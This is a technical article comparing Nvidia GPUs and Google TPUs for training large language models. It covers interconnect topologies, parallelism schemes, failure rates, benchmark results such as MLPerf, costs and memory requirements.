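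Simpson acknowledges that this small change won't deliver peak speed, because a model's matrix sizes and the way developers have split it across chips may suit GPUs. Sequence lengths that vary also remain a problem, and the developers are still working on ways to avoid recompiling. According to Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026), a component for reinforcement learning, a method many companies now use in the later stages of training, is still in preview.

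The evidence from outside Google is stronger for running models than for training them. Meta uses TorchTPU in production, and Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* describes Meta using it to serve finished models. For training, Google reports an MFU of up to 52% on a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. New open models also tend to work on Nvidia's chips first. Shortly before TorchTPU's release, SemiAnalysis observed that vLLM and SGLang, the two leading open-source programs for serving models, focused their release-day support for new models on Nvidia. RadixArk, the company behind SGLang, aims to offer release-day support on TPUs by the first quarter of 2027.

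## How thousands of chips are connected

GPUs and TPUs now multiply matrices in similar ways, but the connections between GPUs still differ greatly from those between TPUs. Chips in a training run have to exchange data at every step. Suppose two GPUs each hold a full copy of a model and process different text. They compute different gradients, and if each GPU updated its copy alone, the copies would diverge. All the GPUs therefore average their gradients before every update. For a 70-billion-parameter model with gradients in BF16, each copy contributes 140 GB. A model of that size also has to be split across chips because it doesn't fit on one, so each chip needs intermediate results from others before it can do its part.

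### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes different text, and the chips average their gradients, commonly by passing them around a ring. Each chip cuts its gradients into as many pieces as there are chips and sends a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes on the sum. After one lap, each chip holds the total for one piece, and a second lap copies every total to every chip. Each chip sends about twice as much data as the gradients contain, whether the ring has 8 chips or 8,000. It can send one layer's gradients while it computes the next layer's, so the exchange need not delay the computation. In a common variant, each chip saves memory by storing only a share of the weights and collecting the rest just before it needs them.

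Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several chips. Much of a Transformer layer is a feed-forward block, in which one matrix lengthens each token's list of numbers and another shortens it. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the list grows from 8,192 numbers to 28,672, so each of eight chips handles 3,584 of them. The chips have to gather the whole input before the block and add up their partial outputs after it. They usually have to wait for this data before continuing.

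In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips (a stage) holds several consecutive layers and passes its activations to the next stage. Gradients travel the other way in the backward pass.

Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by storing different experts on different chips. Each chip sends each token's numbers to the chips that hold the experts chosen for that token, then gets the results back. This is called an all-to-all exchange because any chip may have data for any other.

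The table gives rough traffic for a feed-forward block with two 8,192 × 28,672 matrices and 4,096 tokens in BF16. The last row assumes eight experts per token, all on other chips.

| Scheme | What the chips divide | What they send | How often | Approximate traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the text | gradients | once per update | 1.9 GB per block |
| Tensor | each weight matrix | activations and their gradients | twice per block in each pass | 270 MB per block |
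| Pipeline | the layers | activations and their gradients | once per stage boundary in each pass | 130 MB per boundary |
| Expert | the experts | activations and their gradients, token by token | twice per block in each pass | 2.1 GB per block |

Data-parallel traffic stays the same however many tokens a chip processes, while the traffic of the other schemes grows with every token.

Pipelines send the least but leave chips idle, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches it. With p stages and m microbatches, a pass takes m + p − 1 turns, and each stage works during m of them:

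idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight stages and eight microbatches, each stage is idle for 7/15 of the time, or 47%. Using 64 microbatches cuts idle time to 7/71, or 10%, but requires a larger global batch or smaller microbatches.

The Chinese company DeepSeek found another way to reduce idle time when it trained its V3 model. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, in How To Scale Your Model, describes DeepSeek's schedule, which splits the backward pass in two. Each stage first computes the gradients of its inputs, which the previous stage is waiting for, and computes the gradients of its own weights when it would otherwise be idle. This can remove nearly all the idle time, but the code is complicated.

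### GPUs: fast switches, then slower ones

Nvidia's NVLink connects the eight GPUs in a typical H100 server through four switch chips. Each GPU can send data to any other at 450 GB/s. Network speeds here are one-way. An H100 can receive another 450 GB/s while sending, so sellers can advertise the combined speed of 900 GB/s.

These eight GPUs form a scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by the fastest links. Each GPU reaches other servers through a network card that carries 50 GB/s, a ninth of the NVLink speed. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs* describes Nvidia's reference design, in which 32 servers share eight switches and 16 more switches join four such groups into a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Every GPU can send data at its full 50 GB/s to any other GPU in the cluster. Larger clusters need more layers of switches, and buyers sometimes economise on them. Meta's network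 for Llama 3, for example, had less capacity in its top layer than the servers below could fill.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack extends the scale-up domain to 72 Blackwell GPUs, connected through 18 switches at 900 GB/s per GPU. The speed out of the rack is still 50 GB/s per GPU, one-eighteenth of the speed within it.

Programs often fall short of these figures. How To Scale Your Model reports that H100s rarely exceed 370 GB/s over NVLink. They reach only about 150 GB/s when exchanging 58 MB, the size of one eighth of a feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 70B. TPUs reportedly get close to their full speed with smaller messages, though this comparison comes from people who worked at Google.

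### TPUs: links to the neighbours

Each TPU links directly to its nearest neighbours, without a separate switch. TPU v2, v3, v5e and Trillium chips have four neighbours each in a flat grid, while TPU v4, v5p and Ironwood chips have six in a three-dimensional grid. In a full pod, the end of each row connects back to its beginning, which turns every row into a ring and the grid into a torus.

Each Ironwood chip has six 100 GB/s links, for a total of 600 GB/s, and a pod has up to 9,216 chips. The pod's published bandwidth is consistent with a 16 × 24 × 24 grid. In that grid, a message to the farthest chip would take 32 hops, compared with 61 without the wraparound links. Google Cloud says the TPU 8t keeps the three-dimensional torus and raises the maximum to 9,600 chips.

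Google's published link speeds are not all counted the same way. Jouppi and colleagues give speeds in one direction and point out that some chipmakers report double. Google Cloud advertises 19.2 terabits per second for the TPU 8i and calls this twice the previous figure. Ironwood's links reach 9.6 terabits per second only if both directions are counted, so the advertised number must also count both. The table of pods in Jouppi and colleagues' paper labels total HBM in petabytes, but the values are in terabytes, so Ironwood's 1,769 means about 1.77 petabytes.

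The torus is cheap to extend because the number of links per chip stays constant as the pod grows. Each chip in a TPU pod has its own router, which passes on messages meant for other chips. The reference cluster of 1,024 H100s contains 560 switches, 512 of them inside the servers.

### Cubes and optical switches

In a torus, one failed chip leaves a hole in the grid. Since TPU v4, Google has dealt with this by building pods from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. The 64 chips and their 16 host computers fit in one rack, where cheap electrical cables can connect them. The next size up, a cube of 512 chips, would have needed several racks.

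Each cube has 16 optical links on each face, 96 in total. They run to 48 optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to reflect light from one fibre into another. Each pair of links from opposite faces goes to the same switch, which can join them into a ring or connect them to other cubes. The mirrors take milliseconds to move.

When a chip or host fails, Google can re-aim the mirrors to replace its cube with a spare from anywhere in the pod, then restart the job from its last checkpoint. The job still runs on a complete torus. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, enough for four jobs of 2,048 chips with 16 cubes to spare.

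Host failures are the main worry. A full Ironwood pod has 2,304 hosts, and if each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all of them would be working only about 10% of the time. A single cube's 16 hosts would all be working 98% of the time, so two or three cubes would be down on average, well within the number of spares. This is a little wasteful, because one broken host takes 64 chips out of service when it controls only four. Optical links also cost more than ten times as much as electrical ones, according to *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on the first pods of this kind.

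The mirrors also let a job that needs 128 chips run on any two free cubes, whereas on TPU v3 the scheduler had to find 128 idle chips side by side. Google can use each new cube as soon as it passes its tests, while a v3 pod could not be used until all 1,024 chips were ready. The switches can also join the ends of rows with an offset, making a twisted torus with a shorter average distance between chips. Google runs production jobs on both ordinary and twisted tori of up to 8,192 chips, according to *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026).

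### Which traffic suits which network

Ring exchanges suit a torus very well, because each chip exchanges data only with its neighbours and all the links can be used at once. Data parallelism and tensor parallelism both use ring exchanges. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* presents the scale of Google's network as an advantage over Nvidia, which is true for this kind of traffic.

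In an all-to-all exchange, every chip sends equal amounts of data to all the others. In a full Ironwood pod, half of that data has to cross the middle of the grid, where there are only 768 links in each direction. Each chip can therefore send only about 33 GB/s, although its own links could carry 600 GB/s. An H100 can send about 50 GB/s in the same pattern if the top layer of switches in its cluster has not been reduced to save money.

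The gap is wider in the smaller groups that expert parallelism typically uses. In a 64-chip cube with wraparound links, each Ironwood could send at most 200 GB/s all-to-all, compared with 900 GB/s for each GPU in an NVL72 rack, although the two chips have nearly the same BF16 speed. Comparing the sizes of their domains, 9,216 chips and 72, is therefore misleading for mixture-of-experts models.

The GPU advantage depends on keeping traffic inside the domain. An all-to-all exchange takes 4.5 times as long across two H100 servers as within one, according to the formulas in How To Scale Your Model. DeepSeek still spread V3's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, but it restricted the traffic between the servers. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink connections.

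Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, replaces the torus with a layout called Boardfly, which cuts the largest distance between chips by more than half. Vahdat explained in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* that Google's usual layout was good at moving large amounts of data but not at keeping delay low. Delay matters most when a user is waiting for the next token. In training, chips can send thousands of tokens in each exchange, which probably helps explain why the 8t kept the torus.

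Developers who train on GPUs usually put the most demanding traffic on the fastest links. Meta split Llama 3's matrices over the eight GPUs of a server, its layers over 16 pipeline stages and its training text over 128 copies of the model, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. Splitting the matrices, known as tensor parallelism, creates traffic that chips have to wait for, so Meta kept it on the NVLink connections within each server and sent the lighter pipeline traffic between servers. Developers who train on TPUs need pipelines less because so many chips share fast links.

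### How many tokens it takes to hide the traffic

Data parallelism costs almost no time if the chips can exchange gradients as fast as they compute them. Suppose a model has P parameters and each chip processes b tokens per update. The backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, so a chip with a peak speed of C needs

time for arithmetic = 4Pb / C

The gradients occupy 2P bytes in BF16, and a ring exchange sends about twice that. If the chip can send W bytes per second,

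time for communication = 4P / W

Arithmetic takes longer when b is greater than C / W, which is the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its network bytes per second. The size of the model cancels out.

A chip in a TPU v5p pod can send data to both of its neighbours along an axis at once. How To Scale Your Model assumes 90 GB/s per link, or 180 GB/s for the two, which gives a threshold of 459 × 10¹² / 180 × 10⁹ = 2,550 tokens. Using all three axes triples the bandwidth and lowers the threshold to 850. The same book's chapter on TPUs and Jouppi and colleagues both list the links at 100 GB/s, which would make the thresholds about 2,300 and 765.

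For H100s in separate servers, the calculation is 989 × 10¹² / (400 × 10⁹), or about 2,470 tokens per GPU. It uses the whole server's speed of 400 GB/s because the eight GPUs first add up their gradients over NVLink, and each then exchanges only an eighth of the result through its own 50 GB/s network card.

| System | Peak BF16 (TFLOP/s) | One-way bandwidth (GB/s) | Tokens per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
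| TPU v5p, one axis | 459 | 180 | 2,550 |
| TPU v5p, three axes | 459 | 540 | 850 |
| Ironwood, three axes | 2,307 | 600 | 3,850 |
| H100, servers of 8 | 989 | 400 per server | 2,470 |
| B200, servers of 8 | 2,250 | 400 per server | 5,630 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2,250 | 900 per GPU, inside the rack | 2,500 |

*How To Scale Your Model* concludes that TPUs need far fewer tokens per chip than GPUs. That was true of the v5p and the H100, but the Ironwood TPU computes five times as fast as the v5p and its links are only about as fast. It therefore needs more tokens per chip than the GPUs in an NVL72 rack.

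These thresholds assume that communication overlaps perfectly with arithmetic, and they double if the chips exchange gradients in FP32. They also apply only when data parallelism is used by itself. Llama 3 used batches of about 16 million tokens, or only 1,000 per GPU, but it stayed above the threshold because its pipeline gave each server a sixteenth of the layers, and so a sixteenth of the gradients to exchange. On a v5p, combining data and tensor parallelism can lower the threshold from 850 to about 100 tokens per chip.

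Tensor parallelism has a different limit, which is the width of the feed-forward block divided by C / W. A larger batch doesn't raise this limit, because the arithmetic and the traffic both grow with the number of tokens. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, the limit is 28,672 / 2,200, or 13 chips, which in practice means the eight in one server.

Data parallelism is much harder with mixture-of-experts models, because the chips exchange gradients for every expert even though each token uses only a few. For an open model from OpenAI that uses 4 of its 128 experts for each token, the H100 threshold rises 32-fold to about 79,000 tokens per GPU. Expert parallelism avoids much of this exchange by keeping only some of the experts on each chip.

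Data parallelism is easy between pods. A v5p chip can send only about 6 GB/s over the ordinary data-centre network, but the thousands of chips in a pod share the work of sending one set of gradients. With about 71,000 tokens per pod, or eight per chip in a full pod, the computation takes at least as long as sending the gradients, so the two can overlap without delaying training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way on several v5p pods in more than one data centre.

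### When a chip fails

Vahdat told reporters at the launch of the TPU 8t that "if any one chip fails, computation stops". The other chips can't finish the step without the failed chip's data, so the run goes back to its last checkpoint.

The best-known failure record is from Llama 3's training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, notes that 419 of them were unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 30% of the unexpected interruptions and HBM another 17%. Meta was using 16,384 GPUs, so one unexpected interruption every three hours works out to about one per GPU every six years. Productive training still took up more than 90% of the time because Meta had shortened restarts and checkpoints and automated most of the recovery.

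Failure rates depend on the hardware's reliability as well as the cluster's size. Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, according to *TrainMover* (2024). If Llama 3's GPUs had been no more reliable than those, its training run would have stopped every half hour. But larger clusters need more reliable parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour.

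Google reported goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0, on TPU v4, and 93% for Gemini 2.5, at a larger scale and across several sites. GPU runs have reached similar levels. ByteDance reported 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 95–97% for a recurring job on about 32,000. The companies or developers measured all these figures themselves and may count lost time differently, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence of whether GPUs or TPUs are more reliable.

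The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a much lower goodput, 77%, for a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, and half the recoveries took less than 9.7 minutes. If every recovery had taken 9.7 minutes, they would account for only about 17 hours of the five days lost. Other uses of the cluster took 1.7 days. Most of the rest was probably work the chips had to repeat from the last checkpoint, along with a few long recoveries. Restarting quickly therefore saves little time if checkpoints are far apart.

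Goodput also misses faults that slow a run without stopping it. TrainMover cites a finding that network problems affect 40–50% of large training jobs and slow them by 15–35% on average.

Some faulty chips keep running at full speed but return wrong numbers without any error message, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Meta blamed it for six of Llama 3's interruptions, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Engineers can find such chips by running the same training steps on different servers and comparing the results. During training, Ironwood's vector unit also uses idle moments to repeat randomly chosen operations on different circuits, and a mismatch reveals a defect. Jouppi and colleagues say this has caught faulty chips that every other test had missed.

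## Measured speed and cost of GPUs and TPUs in training

Testers have to time the same training job on GPUs and TPUs to find out which is faster or cheaper, because peak speeds, link speeds and failure rates alone are not enough to predict this. In published results, TPUs range from 40 times as fast as GPUs to less than a quarter as fast. Most of that spread comes from differences the testers didn't control for.

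### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair comparison should use the same model on both chips, with dimensions that suit both. Google Cloud warns against judging TPUs by gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI whose small attention heads suit GPUs better. It suggests models such as Google's own Gemma 4. Google has an interest in that advice, since Gemma's heads of 256 and 512 numbers fit a TPU exactly. A company can choose a new model's dimensions to suit its chips, but if it wants to train an existing design, it needs to know how that design runs.

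A comparison of GPUs and TPUs should also use the same number format and chips of similar age. Nvidia's peak BF16 speed rose sevenfold between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, far more than any plausible gap between a GPU and a TPU of the same year. When a job needs more than one server, the results also depend on the network and the skill of the engineers who tuned the software.

Which chip performs better can also depend on the unit of comparison. Google Cloud recommends measuring tokens per second per chip at several cluster sizes, then dividing by the cost of the chip. In its hypothetical example, a $100 chip with 79% of the speed of a $180 chip does 42% more work per dollar. Comparisons per chip can also be misleading, because a Rubin GPU has two large dies and may use twice the power of an Ironwood TPU.

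### A newer TPU against an older GPU

In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues at Cornell University (2026) compared Google's Trillium TPU (v6e) with Nvidia's A100. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the TPUs completed a training step 3.0 times as fast as the A100s. On a DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, they were 39.9 times as fast.

The A100 is about four years older than Trillium. Trillium's peak BF16 speed is 918 TFLOP/s, 2.9 times the A100's 312 TFLOP/s, so the difference in peak speed alone would roughly account for the Llama result.

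The DeepSeek result depends more on the network. The GPUs were in Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer with four A100s in each server. Links inside a server carry 300 GB/s, and those between servers carry 25 GB/s. The TPUs had 100 GB/s links to their neighbours throughout a pod of up to 256 chips. On this model, communication took up 93.1% of the GPUs' recorded time and 2.0% of the TPUs'. Without any communication, the GPUs' step would have taken about 7% as long, and the TPUs' lead would have fallen from a factor of 39.9 to about 2.8. This estimate is rough because each figure is an average over many runs with different settings, but it is close to the ratio of the chips' peak speeds.

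Ding and colleagues also used recorded runs to simulate better networks. Doubling the number of GPUs on the fast links to eight, as in a typical H100 server, cut the simulated step time by 53.9% for Llama and 46.7% for DeepSeek.

The jobs were very small, which made communication matter even more. Each Llama step processed four sequences of 512 tokens, or 2,048 tokens across the whole system. A GPU or TPU cluster can need that many tokens per chip to hide the exchange of gradients behind computation.

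Software made at least as much difference as hardware. Ding and colleagues had an AI agent tune the same Llama job on 16 A100s in two GPU training frameworks. With the best settings the agent found, TorchTitan took 1.50 seconds per step and Megatron-LM took 0.44, so switching GPU frameworks gave a speed-up of 3.4, compared with 3.0 from switching to TPUs. The headline comparison averages every run in the collection, well tuned or not, and Ding and colleagues don't give the number of chips behind each average. The 3.0 and 39.9 therefore can't be used to rank the two kinds of chip, though the records are good for finding out why a particular run is slow.

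### Four TPUs against two GPUs

A much smaller study comes closest to the decision an ordinary customer faces. In *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU*, Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 31-billion-parameter model to write Verilog, a language for designing circuits. They used LoRA, which makes fine-tuning cheaper by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added beside them. They rented the GPU and TPU systems from Google Cloud and chose them to be similar in price.

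| | TPU v5p | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4 | 2 |
| Combined BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | 1,836 | 1,978 |
| Combined HBM (GB) | 411 | 160 |
| Combined HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| Price per hour | $16.80 | $22.12 |
| Training time (hours) | 3.34 | 5.39 |
| Tokens per second | 763 | 486 |
| Total cost | $56.11 | $119.23 |

The TPU system was 1.61 times as fast as the H100 system and 2.12 times cheaper. It has four chips with two cores each, and the 8 in Google's name for it, "v5p-8", is the number of cores. Per chip, the H100 was 27% faster, at 243 tokens per second against 191. The two systems had nearly equal peak speeds, so the comparison is reasonable in that respect, but the TPU system had two and a half times the memory and 65% more bandwidth.

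The two jobs also differed slightly. On the GPUs, Kishnani and colleagues turned off PyTorch's compiler because it had trouble with Gemma's unusual attention layers, while XLA compiled the whole program for the TPUs. The TPU run learned only from the answers in the training data, about 15% of the tokens, while the GPU run also learned from the prompts. The GPU-trained model solved 69.7% of the test problems on the first try, and the TPU-trained model solved 64.1%. Kishnani and colleagues attribute the gap to chance and the different training objectives, which is plausible, but the two systems still didn't produce equivalent models.

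Both systems also used only a small share of their peak capacity for useful arithmetic. LoRA training takes about 4 FLOP per weight per token, because the original weights need no gradients. By that measure, the TPUs, at 763 tokens per second, reached about 5% of their peak, and the GPUs, at 486, reached about 3%. Padding and recomputation probably used some of the rest. Better tuning of either job could easily reverse the result.

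The TPUs' cost advantage is the product of the 1.61 speed ratio and a price ratio of 1.32, and Google sets both prices. The GPU run would have been cheaper if H100s had rented for less than about $5.20 per hour each, instead of the $11.06 in this study. Moving the code to TPUs took roughly a week of engineering and saved $63 on this run. The savings would cover the cost of that work only for a team that trains many times or on a much larger scale.

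### The same job on 8,192 chips

MLPerf Training avoids several of these problems. This set of tests, run by the industry consortium MLCommons (2026), measures how long a system takes to train a model to a specified quality. The cloud company CoreWeave explains that everyone in the Closed division trains the same reference model. Chipmakers and cloud companies tune their own entries, so experts have tuned the systems on both sides of a comparison.

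The November 2026 round, version 6.1, includes results for Google's Ironwood and Nvidia's GB300 on the same task with the same number of chips. The GB300 is an improved Blackwell GPU, so the two are close in age. Both train part of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The table combines times from Google, NVIDIA (2026), Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* and IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. The last column multiplies the time by the number of chips, so a lower figure means faster training per chip.

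| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,300 |
| Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,700 |
| Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |
| GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,200 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,500 |
| GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 4,100 |
| Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |

With 8,192 chips each, the GB300 system finished 10% sooner than Ironwood. That probably understates the GB300's lead per chip, because both systems were losing efficiency at this size. Google advertises 96% scaling efficiency for Ironwood up to 4,096 chips, but doubling to 8,192 made it only 1.54 times as fast, an efficiency of 77%. In each system's smallest entry above 1,000 chips, Ironwood used about 25% more chip-time than the GB300, though with twice as many chips. A reasonable estimate is that a GB300 did 10–25%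 more work than an Ironwood chip in the same time.

Tuning can change the result by more than that. According to Nvidia, its best time with 8,192 GB300s was 2.02 minutes in June. By November it was 1.53 minutes. Hardwareluxx estimates that software alone improved Nvidia's results by 20–85% between the rounds, depending on the task. If the rules for this task stayed the same, Ironwood's November times would have beaten the GB300's June times at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 chips.

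The number format is a bigger uncertainty. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reported in June that some entrants had used FP4, and that future rounds would require all entrants to state their format. Blackwell GPUs are fastest in FP4, while Google gives Ironwood's speed only in BF16 and FP8. If Nvidia used FP4 for part of its run, some of the gap comes from the format. A buyer may not care, since the model has to reach the same quality either way, but FP4 has a much shorter record in long training runs.

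Rubin is clearly ahead of both. It took 1,024 Rubins 18% less time to finish the task than 2,048 Ironwoods, so each Rubin was about 2.4 times as fast. Rubin is a year newer, though, and Google's chip from the same year as Rubin, the TPU 8t, wasn't entered.

Ironwood also has no results on five of the suite's seven tests, including those for two dense Llama models, an image generator and a recommendation model. The exceptions are DeepSeek-V3 and reinforcement learning. Nvidia's chips have results on all seven. Google submitted ten results, but six were on Nvidia GPUs, and three of the four on TPUs were for DeepSeek-V3.

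The fourth TPU result was on a reinforcement learning task in which Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, practises writing code. Google's 640 Ironwoods took 18.02 minutes. CoreWeave took 22.78 minutes with only 256 GB200s, an older Blackwell system, so the GPUs did about twice as much work per chip. However, the two runs differ in size, and Hardwareluxx found that adding Nvidia chips speeds up this task much less than it speeds up DeepSeek-V3. Google's run also ended at 76.5% accuracy, above the 69% target, so it may have trained for longer than necessary.

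All these runs are far too short to test reliability, because a two-minute run will almost always finish before anything breaks.

### Earlier rounds of the contest

Google's best-known claim of a TPU lead is in its 2023 paper on TPU v4. Google reported that TPU v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 in systems of similar size, and that the A100 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. Both chips date from 2020, but Nvidia was already selling the H100 when the paper came out.

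Nvidia led the November 2024 round of MLPerf. Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* (2024) quotes the analyst Karl Freund, who compared a 102-minute run on 512 Trillium TPUs with a 193-minute run on 64 Blackwell GPUs. That made Blackwell more than four times as fast per chip, although Freund called this kind of calculation "dangerous and inaccurate". The gap isn't surprising, since a B200 has 2.5 times Trillium's peak speed in BF16 and 4.9 times in FP8. The difference is larger in FP8 because Trillium runs no faster in FP8 than in BF16. Ironwood does run faster in FP8, and its peak speed is about the same as a B200's in both formats, which explains most of how Google caught up in two years.

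### Reported utilisation

Companies also publish the model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of their training runs. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 57.4% for retraining Olmo 3 7B on TPUs. The Allen Institute for AI had first trained this open model on GPUs, and the retrained model matched the original on data held out from training. This match is good evidence that a model moved to TPUs can learn just as well. The higher MFU doesn't show that TPUs are more efficient than GPUs, because a 7-billion-parameter model is much easier to spread over a cluster than one with 405 billion.

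A higher MFU doesn't necessarily mean a faster chip. A TPU v5p running at 57% of its peak does 262 TFLOP/s of useful work, while an H100 at 41% does 405 TFLOP/s. Google Cloud considers MFU less useful than tokens per second for comparing chips.

Researchers don't always calculate MFU in the same way. Ding and colleagues reported 50.9% for Trillium and 4.9% for the A100 on Llama 3.1 8B. For the GPUs they divided the arithmetic by the length of the whole step, but for the TPUs they counted only the time when operations that do this arithmetic were running, so waiting didn't lower a TPU's MFU.

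### Price and power

Calculating the cost of training from a chip's measured speed requires a price, and the right price depends on who is paying. Customers who rent TPUs pay Google's costs plus its profit, while those who rent Nvidia GPUs pay for both the cloud company's profit and Nvidia's. When Google trains its own models on TPUs, it pays neither Nvidia's margin nor its own, so TPUs could be cheaper than GPUs for Google even if they weren't for anyone else. Google doesn't publish what a TPU costs it, so outsiders can't check.

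In MLPerf, the Ironwood TPU needed 11% more chip-time than the GB300 at 8,192 chips, so it would be cheaper at any hourly price more than 10% below the GB300's. To compete with Rubin, its hourly price would have to be about 40% of Rubin's.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, doubts that TPUs are cheaper. "I would love to hear them demonstrate the cost advantage of TPUs," he said on a podcast in April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Is Using Nvidia’s Playbook to Build a Rival AI Chip Business*. In the same article, Josh Woods, chief technology officer of Citadel Securities, a trading firm that uses TPUs, said that they ran key workloads at 30% lower cost and up to four times as fast.

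Woods's claim is hard to use as an answer to Huang because Woods didn't identify the GPUs he was comparing with, and the article describes the work only as research software. If both figures describe the same job, the TPUs cost 2.8 times as much per hour as the system they replaced, so renting a bigger system may account for much of the extra speed.

SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (September 2026) answers Huang better, with the first independent tests of Ironwood against Nvidia's B200 and B300. With all the chips using FP8, Ironwood delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar. But these were inference tests, which depend more on memory bandwidth, so the advantage may not carry over to training. Huang's complaint still largely stands there. The Gemma study does report a saving in training, but on a small job that made poor use of the chips, and at prices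 set by Google.

Power is harder still to compare. MLPerf accepts power measurements, and Dell supplied some in 2024, but the published comparisons of Ironwood with Nvidia's chips cover only time. Rough estimates put Ironwood at 1,000 W and Rubin at 1,800–2,300 W, which would reduce Rubin's 2.4-fold lead per chip to 5–35% per watt. Those estimates leave out host computers, switches and cooling. Electricity is a small part of the rental price. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,000 W chip uses 10 cents of electricity an hour, while Google charged $4.20 an hour for a v5p. Performance per watt therefore matters more to a company that has run out of power for its data centre than to one worried about its electricity bill.

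### The comparison still missing

The best evidence, from MLPerf, suggests that the training speeds of GPUs and TPUs of the same age differ by no more than about 25% per chip on one large mixture-of-experts model. A new chip generation or a few months of software work can change the speed by more than that. Price, availability and the cost of moving software are therefore likely to matter more than speed to a buyer choosing between Ironwood and the GB300.

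No such evidence exists for the newest training chips, Rubin and the TPU 8t. In a useful test, Nvidia's and Google's engineers would each train the same large model, in a stated number format, on thousands of chips for long enough that some chips fail. An independent group would measure the power used and report the price a customer would actually pay. Dense models should be tested the same way, because Google hasn't entered Ironwood in MLPerf's dense-model tests.

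## What fills a chip's memory, and how that limits the batch

Fitting a large model into the chips' memory is a problem in itself, which speed tests such as MLPerf don't measure because they time jobs that already fit. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB in BF16. Training the model takes eight times as much memory, plus room for activations, which grow with the amount of text in the microbatch.

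### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most developers train large models in mixed precision, where the chips multiply in a 16-bit format but update a more precise copy of the weights. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) reports how much memory this takes with the Adam optimiser.

| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the multiplications (16-bit) | 2 | 140 GB |
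| Gradient (16-bit) | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weight (FP32) | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages (FP32) | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The master copy prevents small updates from disappearing. BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, however many times the chip repeats the addition. FP32 numbers in the same range are about 0.0000001 apart, which is close enough to preserve the update. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives each weight its own step size.

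At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 GB, which would fill fourteen H100s and leave no room for anything else. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte count, but some software needs more. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* describes adding up gradients in FP32 because BF16 loses small values. This takes another four bytes per parameter and raises the total to 1,400 GB.

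Training entirely in FP32 would also take 16 bytes per parameter: four for the weight, four for the gradient and eight for Adam. Mixed precision therefore doesn't reduce this part of the memory, but it speeds up multiplications and halves the size of activations.

This part of the memory use stays the same whether a chip processes one sequence or a hundred. Adding chips doesn't automatically shrink it, because in plain data parallelism every chip keeps a full copy. In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues found that a GPU with 32 GB ran out of memory on models above 1.4 billion parameters, even though the weights of a model that size take up less than 3 GB.

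### Counting the activations

Activations accumulate during the forward pass, and the chip frees them layer by layer during the backward pass. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for a layer of the kind used in GPT-3:

activation bytes per layer = s b h (34 + 5 a s / h)

Here, s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences in the microbatch, h is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token), and a is the number of attention heads. The formula adds up everything in the layer that the backward pass needs, mostly at two bytes per number.

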